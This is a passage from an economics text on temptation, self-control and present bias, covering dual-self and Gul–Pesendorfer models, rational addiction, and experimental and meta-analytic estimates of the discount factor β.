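The objection applies to some of these models more than others. Schelling's wayward self is clever enough to evade the other self's precautions, which makes it nearly as complex as the person it is supposed to explain. He avoids the difficulty by saying only that people act as if they had two selves. Shefrin and Thaler's selves are much simpler than a person. The doer wants as much satisfaction as possible now, while the planner has consistent preferences over all periods. Neither has a self-control problem of its own that a further self would have to explain.

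A doer that cares only about the next few minutes makes some familiar behaviour harder to explain. Schelling's smoker throws away his cigarettes in disgust, then three hours later goes out looking for a shop that is still open. Such a short-sighted doer would never set out. Fudenberg and Levine gave the doer some foresight in 2012, which makes the search possible but also makes the doer a little more like a person.

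Fudenberg and Levine write that their model can equally well describe "a single 'self' whose overall behavior is determined by the interaction of two subsystems". This answers the objection that the model leads to an endless regress, but it doesn't explain why restraint reduces utility or what determines γ. If economists can infer γ only from the lapses it is meant to explain, the explanation is circular. The cake experiment helps because Shiv and Fedorikhin made self-control harder with a memory task and then observed more people choosing the cake.

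The mathematics doesn't require two selves either. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the game between the two selves has the same solution as the problem of one person who maximises her satisfaction over time and loses some of it whenever she resists a more enjoyable option.

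## Temptation in a person with consistent preferences

*Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) presents a theory of self-control with a single self instead of two conflicting ones. In this theory, a person whose preferences never change may still want fewer options, because resisting an available temptation is unpleasant.

In their example, a woman decides in the morning where to have lunch. She isn't hungry yet and prefers a vegetarian dish to a hamburger, but she knows that by lunchtime she will crave the hamburger. She can avoid that temptation by going to a vegetarian restaurant, although even there she may have to resist an unhealthy dessert. If she goes somewhere that serves both dishes, she may still order the vegetarian one, but she will have to fight the craving.

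### Preferences over menus

Gul and Pesendorfer ask which menu a person prefers before she has to choose from it, whereas economists usually ask which option she prefers. A menu is any set of options that will be open to her later, even a set of one. For the office worker, {exercise, nap} is an evening when she can do either, and {exercise} is one when she has to go to the gym.

Someone who never feels temptation judges a menu by its best item, so adding something worse makes no difference to her. If the office worker prefers exercise to a nap when she considers each alone, her ranking of the three menus shows how the nap affects her.

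| Ranking of the menus | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| {exercise} equal to {exercise, nap}, both above {nap} | The nap doesn't tempt her |
| {exercise} above {exercise, nap}, which is above {nap} | The nap tempts her, and she expects to resist |
| {exercise} above {exercise, nap}, which is equal to {nap} | The nap tempts her, and she expects to give in |

All three rankings satisfy a condition that Gul and Pesendorfer call set betweenness. If a person likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then the combined menu is no better than A and no worse than B. They derive this from two assumptions about temptation: an option she doesn't choose can only make her worse off, and only the most tempting option on the menu has this effect.

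To see why the condition follows, suppose she has the combined menu. Whatever she chooses from it also appears on one of the original menus, where she could have had it with no more temptation, so the combined menu can't be better than both. Its most tempting item also comes from one of the original menus. That menu alone would have tempted her just as much and given her less choice, so the combined menu can't be worse than both.

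The condition excludes some plausible preferences. Suppose a dieter will crave either cake or crisps tomorrow, but doesn't know which. A menu of salad and cake tempts her only if she craves cake, and a menu of salad and crisps only if she craves crisps. A menu with all three is sure to tempt her, so she may like it less than either smaller menu. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptations can violate the condition if they are random or add up, but they set such cases aside to stay close to the standard model. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that the condition therefore rules out plausible forms of temptation. It also excludes people who like the combined menu best because they aren't sure what they will want.

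### The cost of resisting

Gul and Pesendorfer combine set betweenness with three conditions adapted from the standard theory of choice under risk. A person's ranking of menus must be complete and free of cycles, it must not jump when a menu changes very slightly, and it must not change when she mixes both menus with the same third one by lottery. They prove that a person satisfies all four conditions exactly when she ranks menus by a formula of this form:

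U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

Here u(x) is the value of an option when it is the only one available, and v(x) measures how tempting it is. The person chooses the option with the highest sum of u and v. If that option is also the most tempting, her utility is its u. Otherwise, her utility is its u minus the cost of self-control, which is the difference in v between the most tempting option and the one she chooses.

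Suppose u is 10 for exercise and 4 for a nap, and exercise isn't tempting, so its v is 0. The table shows what happens when the nap is moderately tempting and when it is very tempting.

| | v(nap) = 5 | v(nap) = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of {exercise} | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 |
| u + v for exercise, and for the nap | 10 and 9 | 10 and 12 |
| What she does if she can choose | Exercises | Naps |
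| Value of {exercise, nap} | 10 − 5 = 5 | 12 − 8 = 4 |
| Value of {nap} | 4 + 5 − 5 = 4 | 4 + 8 − 8 = 4 |

With the moderate temptation, the office worker exercises whether or not she could have napped. But she would give up as much as 5 units to make the nap unavailable, because resisting it makes her that much worse off. With the strong temptation, she naps if she can, and would give up as much as 6 units to make the nap unavailable. She switches from exercising to napping when v(nap) passes 6, the difference between the two values of u. Above 6, a stronger temptation does her no further harm, because she gives in instead of resisting.

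Her preferences are consistent even when she naps. If v(nap) is 8 and both options are open, exercising is worth 10 − 8 = 2 to her and napping is worth 4. On Monday she agrees that she should nap on Tuesday if she is going to have the choice, but she would prefer not to have it. Her preferences therefore meet Ericson and Laibson's definition of consistency, which takes into account which options are available. Someone with present bias would disagree with their own later self about what to do when both options are open.

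Gul and Pesendorfer get this consistency by letting preferences depend on the options a person had as well as the one she chose. Exercising with no alternative and exercising beside an inviting sofa are then different outcomes. They note that economists had already used the same device to remove an inconsistency in choices under risk. A sceptic might reply that almost any preference reversal disappears if the outcomes are described in enough detail. The theory therefore needs a prediction that models of changing preferences don't make.

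In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a person facing a moderate temptation can value commitment even if she would resist the temptation without it. A person with present bias who is sure that she will exercise, by contrast, has no reason to pay for an arrangement that makes her do so. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that, in their model, a person exercises self-control only if she would prefer some smaller menu from which she would choose the same thing. Fudenberg and Levine's dual-self model makes the same prediction, since its cost of self-control has the same form if v, which measures how tempting an option is, equals γ times the option's immediate satisfaction.

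### A story during a dull task

This prediction is hard to test with ordinary records, because a man who empties his house of alcohol may be avoiding the effort of resisting it, or he may expect to drink it. To tell which, a researcher would have to leave the alcohol in the house of someone who wanted it gone and see whether he drank it. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, ran a laboratory version of this test with 120 participants at New York University.

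One experiment used gossip as the temptation. Each participant wrote down a strange or incredible event from their life, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. The participants then had to watch a four-digit number that changed every second for up to an hour. At five random moments, the computer prompted them for the last number they had seen, and each correct answer earned $2. Anyone who read the winning story during the task would be paid for only four of the five answers.

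Before starting, the participants ranked three arrangements: no access to the story, guaranteed access with the lower pay, and a free choice during the task. Half the time, the computer gave people the free choice whatever their ranking. Otherwise it drew an arrangement at random, with better odds for the ones they had ranked higher. Toussaert could therefore see what people who had asked for no access chose when the decision was left to them.

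| | Result |
|---|---|
| Ranked no access first, the free choice second and certain access last | 43 of 120 (36%) |
| Share expected if people had ranked at random | 7.7% |
| Of the 43, expected someone with the same ranking to read the story | 1 |
| Of the 27 among them who got the free choice, read the story | 1 |
| Of the 60 other people who got the free choice, read the story | 15 (25%) |

The 43 wanted to remove an option that almost none of them expected to use, and those who kept it almost never used it. Toussaert also asked what people would give, in cents or extra minutes of work, to get an arrangement they ranked higher. Counting those who would give nothing as indifferent lowered the share with this ranking to 23 percent. Only 2.5 percent ranked no access first and the other two arrangements equal, as someone who expects to give in would.

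The last figure doesn't show that present bias is rare, because the experiment can detect it only in people who foresee their own bias perfectly and have no doubt about what they will do. A naive person with present bias expects to resist without effort, so she would rank no access and the free choice equally, just like someone the story doesn't tempt.

Doubt could also explain the main result. The office worker's values of 10, 5 and 4 would fit a person who expects to nap on five evenings out of six and to resist without effort on the other. Toussaert therefore examined what the 43 would pay to replace the free choice with no access. If they feared giving in, those who thought they were more likely to give in should have been willing to pay more, but they were not. Those with some interest in the story would pay 20 cents on average, and the others 7 cents. This supports the explanation that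 resisting takes effort, although 43 people are too few to settle the matter.

Toussaert also tested whether resisting the story made people's work worse. Among those without access to it, 52 percent answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32 percent of those free to choose. The difference was only marginally significant after she allowed for people's rankings. It could also come from distraction, which is not quite the same as an effort of will.

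About a third of the participants initially ranked the free choice first, which violates set betweenness. Many of them would pay nothing for it, and the share roughly halved once Toussaert took payment into account. She also points out that people ranked the arrangements and did the task within two hours in a quiet laboratory, which gave their preferences little opportunity to change. A longer experiment in ordinary surroundings might find more present bias and less successful resistance to temptation.

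The result matters for policy because a restriction may help people whose behaviour it doesn't change. Toussaert gives the example of a ban on smoking in public places. It could spare a former smoker the effort of refusing cigarettes even if he would never have relapsed. Counting relapses would miss this benefit. A tax would not help him in the same way, because it works by changing what people buy, and he already buys no cigarettes.

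### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, had defended consistent preferences in a harder case, arguing that even strong addictions usually result from a plan that takes the future into account. Their addict keeps consuming because his past consumption has changed what further consumption is worth to him, not because resisting temptation itself lowers his utility.

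In Becker and Murphy's model, a person's satisfaction depends on how much of a drug he takes now and on a stock that represents his past use. The stock grows as he consumes and fades with time. If the drug is harmful, a larger stock makes any given dose less satisfying, but it reduces his satisfaction without the drug even more, so he gains more by taking it. Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to something if consuming more of it now leads him to consume more later. This is more likely if he discounts the future heavily or if the effects of past consumption fade quickly.

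A two-year example with illustrative numbers shows how such a person plans. Smoking for a year is worth 5 if the person didn't smoke the year before, and not smoking is worth 0. After a year of smoking, another year of it is worth 4 and abstaining is worth −4. Cigarettes cost 3 this year, and the person doesn't discount the future.

| Plan | Price stays at 3 | Price will rise to 7 next year |
|---|---|---|
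| Smoke both years | (5 − 3) + (4 − 3) = 3 | (5 − 3) + (4 − 7) = −1 |
| Smoke this year only | (5 − 3) − 4 = −2 | (5 − 3) − 4 = −2 |
| Smoke next year only | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 7 = −2 |
| Never smoke | 0 | 0 |

If the price stays the same, he smokes in both years. If he learns of the rise in advance, he never starts, although this year's price hasn't changed. Someone who ignores the future would start anyway, since 5 is more than 3. He would then pay 7 next year to keep smoking, because −3 is better than −4.

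The main sign of a rational addict is therefore that they consume less today when a future price rise is announced. Becker and Murphy also predict that people respond more to a lasting price change than to a temporary one, and more in the long run than at first. If the addiction is strong enough, there is a critical stock of past consumption above which consumption climbs and below which it falls to zero. A stressful period can then leave someone addicted long after it ends. The model also implies that people end strong addictions abruptly. Consuming a lot now is worthwhile only if they will keep consuming later, so a person who has decided to stop has little reason to taper off.

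Becker and Murphy compare addicts who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, both groups mean that they will act once they find a way to make the long-term benefit exceed the short-term loss.

### What smokers' responses show

Smokers respond to distant consequences. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that information about the health risks of smoking had reduced cigarette consumption per person by 34 percent 11 years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health. In *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, Becker, Grossman and Murphy used sales in American states from 1955 to 1985 to estimate that a permanent 10 percent price rise cuts smoking by 4 percent in the short run and 7.5 percent in the long run. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and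 less educated people behaved much more short-sightedly than others.

The statistical test behind much of this research can mistake any steady pattern of consumption for forward planning. When Auld and Grootendorst applied it to total sales of other goods in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, milk, eggs and oranges also seemed rationally addictive. Later researchers proposed a different specification, under which smokers still seem to plan ahead but milk drinkers do not.

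Gruber and Kőszegi (2000), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, found a cleaner test in tax increases that American states had enacted but not yet put into effect. Smoking fell after the announcement but before the taxes rose. This is good evidence that smokers look ahead, but it doesn't show that their preferences are consistent. When Gruber and Kőszegi added present bias to Becker and Murphy's model, it still predicted the fall. In the two-year example, starting to smoke before the price rise is worth 2 − 0.7 × 3 = −0.1 to someone with β = 0.7, so he doesn't start either.

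If smokers carry out a consistent plan, the government has reason to tax them only for the harm they do to others. If they have present bias, a tax can also reduce the harm they do to themselves. Gruber and Kőszegi estimated that present bias raises the best tax by at least a dollar a pack.

Addicts' efforts to restrict their own choices are better evidence against Becker and Murphy's model than addicts' responses to prices are. The addict in their model values a set of options only by the best one in it, so he would never pay to have the drug removed. Becker and Murphy believe that addicts are often unhappy, but would be unhappier if someone stopped them from consuming. Gul and Pesendorfer can explain why addicts restrict themselves while still assuming that their preferences are consistent.

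### Who gains from a restriction

Suppose a friend takes away the office worker's chance to nap on Tuesday. In Strotz's model, this helps her Monday self at the expense of her Tuesday self, and someone has to decide whose wishes count. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, she has only one set of preferences, and by those she is better off. No self overrules another, whether she gives in to the nap or arranges to avoid it. Becker and Murphy's addict also has only one set of preferences, but taking away his drug makes him worse off.

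For a person who can never resist temptation, Gul and Pesendorfer's model predicts the same behaviour as Strotz's. If the office worker asks her friend to collect her and would otherwise always nap, we can't tell from her choices whether she is stopping a later self from napping or sparing herself the temptation.

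## How strong is present bias? Money, work and food

The office worker who naps on Tuesday with a β of 0.7 would go to the gym with a β of 0.95, because the 8 units of later benefit would then count for 7.6, more than the 6 units of effort. How much present bias explains therefore depends on its strength. Economists have estimated β for students dividing up payments, volunteers doing tedious work and households managing their savings and debts. The estimates range from about 0.5 to slightly above 1, and much of the variation depends on whether people chose between payments or between things they would do or consume.

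### Less money sooner or more money later

Most experiments on discounting ask people to choose between less money sooner and more money later. Cohen and colleagues searched for papers that had measured time preferences, and more than 60 percent of those they found used this task. The experimenter uses a series of these choices to find two payments that a person likes equally. Someone who is indifferent between $20 today and $30 in a week requires a 50 percent return to wait.

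That return shows how she discounts satisfaction only if she enjoys the money when it arrives. Nearly 90 percent of the papers assumed that people spend each payment on receipt, on top of what they would have spent anyway. But anyone with savings or a credit card can choose when to spend. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a 20-year-old who spreads her spending over her whole life should spend about $5 more a year if she unexpectedly receives $100. Getting the $100 a month later would barely change her life this month.

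Ramsey's argument about borrowing and lending implies that such a person should treat the experiment as an investment. If she can borrow and save at 15 percent a year, she should wait when the experiment offers 30 percent and take the money now when it offers 10 percent, however patient she is. We can therefore learn the bank's interest rate from her answers, but not her δ or β.

Robin Cubitt and Daniel Read showed in 2007 that the return a person requires to wait for money need not reveal her own discounting, even when it falls between the rate she earns on savings and the usually higher rate she pays to borrow. She may prefer consuming an extra $20 tomorrow to consuming an extra $15 today, and still choose to receive $15 today over $20 tomorrow, because she can spend part of the $15 today and part tomorrow.

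Several studies suggest that people separate receiving money from spending it. Ernesto Reuben, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales offered people a cheque immediately or a larger one two weeks later. More than half of those who took the immediate cheque waited more than two weeks to cash it, so they could have taken the larger one and spent the money just as soon. Erin Krupka and Melvin Stephens looked at the answers of 1,194 Americans in the early 1970s and found that people required a lower return for waiting after their finances improved.

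A shortage of cash can also make someone look present-biased. Leandro Carvalho, Stephan Meier and Stephanie Wang questioned some people on low incomes before payday and others after it. Those questioned before payday showed more present bias in their choices about money, but not significantly more in their choices about work.

On the other side, Steffen Andersen and his colleagues found that their Danish data fitted best if people spent the payments as soon as they received them. However, they used choices between gambles to estimate how satisfaction depends on money, and they assumed that people would also spend any winnings at once.

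### Curved utility, distrust and inconvenience

Experimenters often present the choices as a list: $10 today or $11 tomorrow, $10 today or $12 tomorrow, and so on. The line where a person switches to the later payment gives a range for the return she requires. David Freeman and others found that people required higher returns on such lists than when they had to state an amount themselves.

Estimating a discount function from the switching point also requires an assumption about how satisfaction grows with money. Suppose someone spends each payment as soon as she gets it and is indifferent between $81 now and $100 in a month. If satisfaction is proportional to money, she gives next month a weight of 0.81. But if it grows with the square root of money, the two payments bring 9 and 10 units of satisfaction, and the weight is 0.9. An economist who wrongly assumes proportionality will overestimate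 her impatience. If all her discounting comes from present bias, he will estimate her β at 0.81 when it is really 0.9.

Andersen and his colleagues tried to correct for this in 2008 by measuring the curvature of utility from people's choices between gambles. The correction lowered their estimate of the yearly discount rate from 25 percent to 10 percent. It relies on the assumption that the same curve governs choices about both risk and time.

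Distrust is harder to separate from present bias because it can have exactly the same effect. If a person thinks there is one chance in ten that a promised payment will never arrive, she multiplies the value of every future payment by 0.9, just as she would with a β of 0.9. Inconvenience can have a similar effect. Someone who is handed today's payment, but has to return to the laboratory or look out for a letter to get a later one, may take today's just to save trouble.

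### Dividing payments between two dates

*Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets* (Andreoni and Sprenger, 2012) introduced a way to estimate curvature and discounting from the same choices. In a convex time budget, a person divides 100 tokens between a sooner and a later date. Tokens are usually worth more at the later date. She puts all her tokens on one date if her satisfaction is proportional to money, but may split them if each extra dollar adds less satisfaction than the last.

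In the table's example, tokens are worth 16 cents at the sooner date and 20 cents at the later one. The person's satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment, her δ is 1 and her β is 0.8.

| Sooner date | Tokens for the sooner date | Sooner payment | Later payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five weeks away | 44 | $7.11 | $11.11 |
| Today | 56 | $8.89 | $8.89 |

In each case, she moves tokens until the last one would add the same discounted satisfaction at either date. When both dates are in the future, β cancels out, and she allocates more tokens to the later date because they are worth more then. When the sooner date is today, β weights the later payment by 0.8, which exactly offsets the 25 percent return for waiting, so she makes the payments equal. The economist can infer β from the difference between the two rows, curvature from how strongly people respond to changes in the value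 of tokens, and δ from how they respond to longer delays.

Andreoni and Sprenger gave 45 such budgets to 97 students at the University of California, San Diego. The sooner payment was due that day, in a week or in five weeks, and the later one 5, 10 or 14 weeks after that. The yearly interest rates ranged from zero to more than 1,000 percent.

They took care to make payments on different dates equally reliable and convenient. All the students lived on campus, and every payment, including those due the same day, went to their locked mailboxes. Each student received half of a $10 participation fee on each date, so that even those who put all their tokens on one date would get two cheques. Students addressed the envelopes themselves and wrote the amounts and dates inside the flaps. They also got Andreoni's business card, and he promised that if a payment didn't arrive, they could contact him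 and he would have it delivered by hand. In a survey, 97 percent said they trusted that they would be paid.

The students allocated about the same number of tokens to the sooner date whether it was that day, a week away or five weeks away. The main estimate of β was 1.004, with a standard error of 0.002, and the other estimates ranged up to 1.028. The students discounted by about 30 percent a year, much less than in most earlier experiments. Their utility was only slightly curved, and 36 of the 97 never split their tokens. The curvature estimated from their budgets was unrelated to their choices between gambles, which casts doubt on using gambles to correct for curvature.

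Andreoni and Sprenger suggested that some of the present bias in earlier experiments came from a lack of trust or from inconvenience, but they did not conclude that present bias is a myth. They acknowledged that even the same-day payments reached the mailboxes after a delay. If only instant rewards tempt people, the experiment could not have detected present bias. They added that theories of present bias concern consumption, so researchers should be surprised to find it in choices about money when people have even modest savings.

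### Whether the same people keep to their plans

The San Diego students made all their choices on one day. In a 2015 experiment, Yoram Halevy brought students back after four weeks to choose again between payments a week apart, which let him test stationarity, time invariance and time consistency separately for each person.

Students who violated stationarity, and whom most researchers would have called present-biased, often kept to their earlier choices when the time came. Others gave stationary answers on the first day but later changed their minds. Both groups must have violated time invariance, since any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Switching between the two questions asked on the first day was therefore an unreliable sign that a student would abandon a plan.

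Because the experiment used money, some of the changes of mind may have come from a sudden need for cash.

### Tedious work

Measuring present bias with work avoids some of these difficulties, because people can't save or borrow hours of work as they can money. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), in *Working over Time*, asked people at the University of California, Berkeley, to divide two kinds of work between two dates a week apart. One was transcribing blurred Greek letters, and the other was playing a slow version of Tetris. The exchange rate between the dates varied, so postponing one task could mean doing more or less than one later.

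Participants chose their allocations in advance, and again on the day the earlier work was due. A lottery determined which allocation they had to carry out. Everyone had to do a small minimum amount of work on both dates, so nobody could avoid the trouble of starting work on one date by moving every task to the other.

When the day came, people allocated about 9 percent less work to it than they had planned. The estimate of β was about 0.89 for work and about 0.97 in a companion experiment on money. The difference fits the idea that people care much more about when they do or consume something than about when they are paid.

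Weeks later, the participants could choose to make their advance allocation much more likely to count than the one they would make on the day. When this option was free, 59 percent chose it. People who had shown more present bias in their work were more likely to choose it, as would be expected if they had some idea that they would want to postpone the work. Because present bias helped predict this separate decision, it can be more than a mistake in filling in one set of answers.

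In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (2019), Augenblick and Rabin used similar transcription work but asked people how many tasks they were willing to do at various wages, both immediately and on later dates. They also asked people to predict what they would choose when a later date arrived. Participants chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks when the work was immediate. Augenblick and Rabin estimated β at 0.83.

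Participants' predictions were much closer to what they wanted in advance than to what they chose on the day. Augenblick and Rabin estimated that people foresaw at most 24 percent of their present bias, which means that with an actual β of 0.83, they expected a β of at least 0.96. This is less foresight than the interest in commitment in the earlier experiment might suggest, but commitment was free there, so even slight doubts about their later choices could have led people to accept it.

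Work is also an imperfect measure of present bias, because experimenters control only part of a person's day. After a tiring session, a participant may spend the rest of the afternoon relaxing instead of doing housework. She has then moved some of the effort to another time, much as she could with money.

Measured present bias also depends on how soon the work begins. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, cite research by Augenblick in which a delay of a few hours greatly reduced present bias. An experiment that treats everything due today as the present may therefore combine a strong bias for work due in the next few minutes with a much weaker one for work due that evening.

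Most experiments carry out only one of a person's many decisions, chosen at random, which may also hide some present bias. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide about 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days ahead and again when the work was imminent. The workers showed far more present bias when their decision was certain to be carried out. If other researchers confirm this result, many existing estimates of β are too high.

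### Snacks, films and groceries

Food can bring satisfaction within seconds. In a 1998 study, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked people to choose one of eight snacks, some healthy and some not, to eat a week later. When the week was up, the researchers unexpectedly let them choose again. Participants picked an unhealthy snack 51 percent of the time when choosing a week ahead and 83 percent of the time when choosing what to eat immediately.

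Read and van Leeuwen also varied whether people were hungry when they chose and whether they would be hungry when they ate. A person who is hungry now may wrongly assume she will be just as hungry next week, so experimenters need to distinguish the effect of hunger from that of delay. The percentages above are averages over all these conditions.

The shift towards unhealthy snacks is large, but economists can't convert it into a value of β without knowing how much each person enjoys a chocolate bar and how much she cares about its effect on her health. A person with a β of 0.95 might switch if she found the two snacks almost equally attractive, while someone with a β of 0.6 might choose fruit both times.

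Preferences also may not have changed at all, since Gul and Pesendorfer's theory of temptation allows the same switch in a person with consistent preferences. Ericson and Laibson use the term "present-focused" for any preferences that make people more likely to choose immediate pleasure when choosing for now than when choosing for later. The term covers temptation as well as present bias, and it does not imply that the choice is a mistake.

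Other experiments, with films and juice, have produced similar results. Read, Loewenstein and Shobana Kalyanaraman found in 1999 that people tended to pick undemanding films for the same day and more serious ones for a later week. In 2007 McClure and his colleagues kept people thirsty for three hours, fed them salty snacks and offered them squirts of juice.

| Choice offered | Chose the earlier juice |
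|---|---|
| Now or in 5 minutes | about 40% |
| In 10 minutes or in 15 | about 30% |
| In 20 minutes or in 25 | about 20% |

The beta-delta model can explain the difference between the first row and the second. But if only the next few minutes count as the present, it predicts no difference between the second and the third, because both juices are in the future. A hyperbola fits this pattern better. Beta-delta's advantage in some experiments with delayed payments may therefore not extend to thirst over a few minutes.

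In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (2020), Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger studied food choices outside the laboratory. They ran two home grocery delivery programmes in which customers chose their food in advance and could exchange some of it on delivery. Many customers made exchanges, and their choices on delivery differed substantially from their advance ones. About half accepted an offer to commit to their advance choice.

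The customers who accepted had been less inconsistent than those who refused, the reverse of the Berkeley result. Sadoff and her colleagues suggest that people with the most serious self-control problems may be the least aware of them. Demand for commitment is therefore a poor substitute for a direct measure of β, because it depends on foresight as well as present bias.

Researchers who compare food and money usually find that people discount food more steeply. Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales found much higher discount rates for chocolate than for money, although people who were impatient for one were somewhat more likely to be impatient for the other. Diego Ubfal found that households in rural Uganda generally discounted sugar, beef and plantains more than money.

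Some of the difference may come from curvature. A second portion of ice cream usually adds less pleasure than the first, while a second $10 is nearly as useful as the first. Many of these studies assume that satisfaction is proportional to quantity for both, which makes people seem more impatient than they are, especially for food. But Cohen and colleagues point out that studies of actual consumption also find that people change their choices over time, which curvature alone does not explain.

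### What households do with their money

Economists can also infer how people discount the future from how households save, borrow and spend over their lives. Many American households hold substantial wealth in their homes and pensions while borrowing on credit cards at high interest. Someone patient enough to build up that wealth would ordinarily avoid the debt. Exponential discounting has trouble explaining both the wealth and the debt because it assumes a single discount rate.

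In the beta-delta model, a δ close to 1 makes a household want to save for retirement, while a low β makes it spend whatever money it can easily reach. A household with both keeps most of its wealth in forms that are hard to spend, such as a house. Laibson, Peter Maxted, Andrea Repetto and Jeremy Tobacman simulated households with uncertain incomes, credit cards, and both liquid and illiquid assets, and estimated the β and δ that best reproduced actual households' wealth and debt. Their 2017 estimates, as reported by Cohen and colleagues, were β = 0.50 and δ = 0.96.

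This β is far lower than the laboratory estimates, but the two are not directly comparable. The simulated households decide once a year, so the model treats a whole year as the present. O'Donoghue and Rabin warned that such long periods can exaggerate impatience. The estimate also depends on the rest of the model being right. A household that keeps cash in reserve because it expects to lose access to credit, or that does not understand its credit card's interest rate, may appear present-biased when it is not.

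Jesse Shapiro found that Americans who received food stamps consumed 10 to 15 percent fewer calories at the end of the monthly cycle than at the start. Exponential discounting could explain this drop only if people discounted implausibly heavily from day to day. Among people living on social security payments, Giovanni Mastrobuoni and Matthew Weinberg found a β well below 1 for those with little cash or credit to fall back on, and a β indistinguishable from 1 for the others.

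Looking for a job provides another test, because the effort comes now and the benefit later. Stefano DellaVigna and Daniele Paserman showed that how hard unemployed people search depends mainly on β, while the lowest wage they will accept depends mainly on δ, since they will earn that wage long into the future. Using this difference, Paserman estimated a β of about 0.5 for low-income workers and 0.9 for high-income workers.

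### Combining the estimates

Results can differ between experiments because of chance, participants or methods. A meta-analysis combines many estimates and usually gives more weight to the more precise ones. The largest meta-analysis of β is Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, which covers 86 studies. Its results differ noticeably from those of an earlier draft, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2021), *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias*, which had 81 estimates from 62 papers. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals.

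| Version | β for money | β for other rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 draft, uncorrected | 0.82 (0.74 to 0.90) | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.85) |
| 2021 draft, corrected for selective reporting | 0.87 (0.82 to 0.92) | No sign of selective reporting |
| Version in *Management Science* | 0.938 (0.905 to 0.972), corrected | 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857), no sign of selective reporting |

The correction matters because researchers may be more likely to report results that show present bias. Imprecise estimates should scatter on both sides of the true value. In the 2021 data on money, however, many more imprecise estimates were far below the average than far above it. Cheung and colleagues removed the estimates that made the pattern lopsided, calculated a new average, and filled in the missing estimates on the other side. The filled-in estimates are guesses about unreported results, so the corrected figure depends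 on the assumption that the estimates would be symmetrical if every result were reported.

A few very low estimates also lower the averages. The simple mean for money in the 2021 draft was 0.86, but the median was 0.96. Of the estimates, 57 percent showed significant present bias, 36 percent were statistically indistinguishable from no bias, and 7 percent showed a bias towards the future.

Imai and colleagues analysed 220 estimates from 28 articles that used convex time budgets. Cheung and colleagues report that the average β in that analysis was between 0.95 and 0.97, and they found 0.98 with the same method in their own data. Imai and colleagues detected modest selective reporting and found that estimates varied mainly with the type of reward. For money, estimates also varied with how long people had to wait for a supposedly immediate payment.

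Convex budgets are therefore associated with less present bias than choice lists, but the method may not be the reason. In the 2021 draft, the difference was no longer significant once Cheung and colleagues controlled for the studies' other features. Correcting for curved utility made no significant difference to β either. Nor did it matter whether choices had real consequences, which is surprising if one expects temptation to require a real reward.

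According to the latest figures, present bias for money is small but statistically distinguishable from zero. With a β of 0.938, the office worker would reverse her plan to exercise only if her 6 units of effort brought her between 6 and 6.4 units of benefit. With a β of 0.75, that range would widen to between 6 and 8. The benefit in the running example is exactly 8, so at that β she would be indifferent between exercising and napping.

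The figure of 0.75 averages over rewards that may have little in common. Cheung and colleagues find that present bias is stronger for work than for money, but weaker for work than for consumption. The draft had only 13 estimates for rewards other than money, six of them for work and two for food, so its averages for each of these rewards were much less certain than its average for money. The meta-analysis also assumes the beta-delta formula. Its results are evidence against exponential discounting but can't show whether beta-delta is better than a hyperbola.

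### Differences between people

The confidence intervals describe uncertainty about the average β, and an individual's β may lie far outside them. Cheung and colleagues found stronger present bias in the general adult population than among university students. They point out that people who turn up on time for a laboratory session may be better than average at keeping to plans. Present bias was also stronger in school and workplace experiments than in laboratory experiments, and weaker in online ones.

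A person probably does not have one β for everything. Cheung and colleagues knew of only two studies that had compared the same people's present bias for different rewards. In their own study of Chinese teenagers, the correlation between β for money and β for food was 0.60. In Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger's experiment, the correlation between β for money and β for work was −0.05, so a person's present bias about payments barely predicted how much work they would put off.

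## Other explanations of the same choices

An estimate of β measures how much extra weight a person's choices give to the present but doesn't explain why. The person may doubt that the later reward will arrive, misjudge the length of the wait, get a hard calculation wrong, or learn something between making a plan and carrying it out. Economists and psychologists have proposed each of these as an alternative to present bias, and two of them produce exactly Mazur's hyperbola.

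### Rewards that may disappear

A blackbird is waiting for raspberries to ripen, but a flock of crows may strip the bush first. If the crows come at random at a constant rate λ, the berries survive a delay D with probability e^(−λD). Even a perfectly patient bird should multiply the value of the berries by this probability, and so discount them exponentially.

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considered an animal that doesn't know λ, the hazard rate. Suppose its beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k. The chance that the reward survives is then the average of e^(−λD) over all possible hazards:

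∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λD) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + D) = 1/(1 + kD)

In Mazur's formula, the discount rate falls with delay because a reward that has already lasted a long time probably had a low risk of being lost all along.

A patient person with these beliefs and k = 1 per day would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because she thinks the offer has only a 50% chance of surviving until then. But she would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. If 30 days pass and the offer still stands, its survival is evidence that the hazard is low, and her estimate of the hazard falls from 1 per day to 1/31. The $110 then has a 31/32 chance of surviving another day and is worth about $106.60 to her, so she still waits. Her answers violate stationarity and time invariance, but her preferences are consistent.

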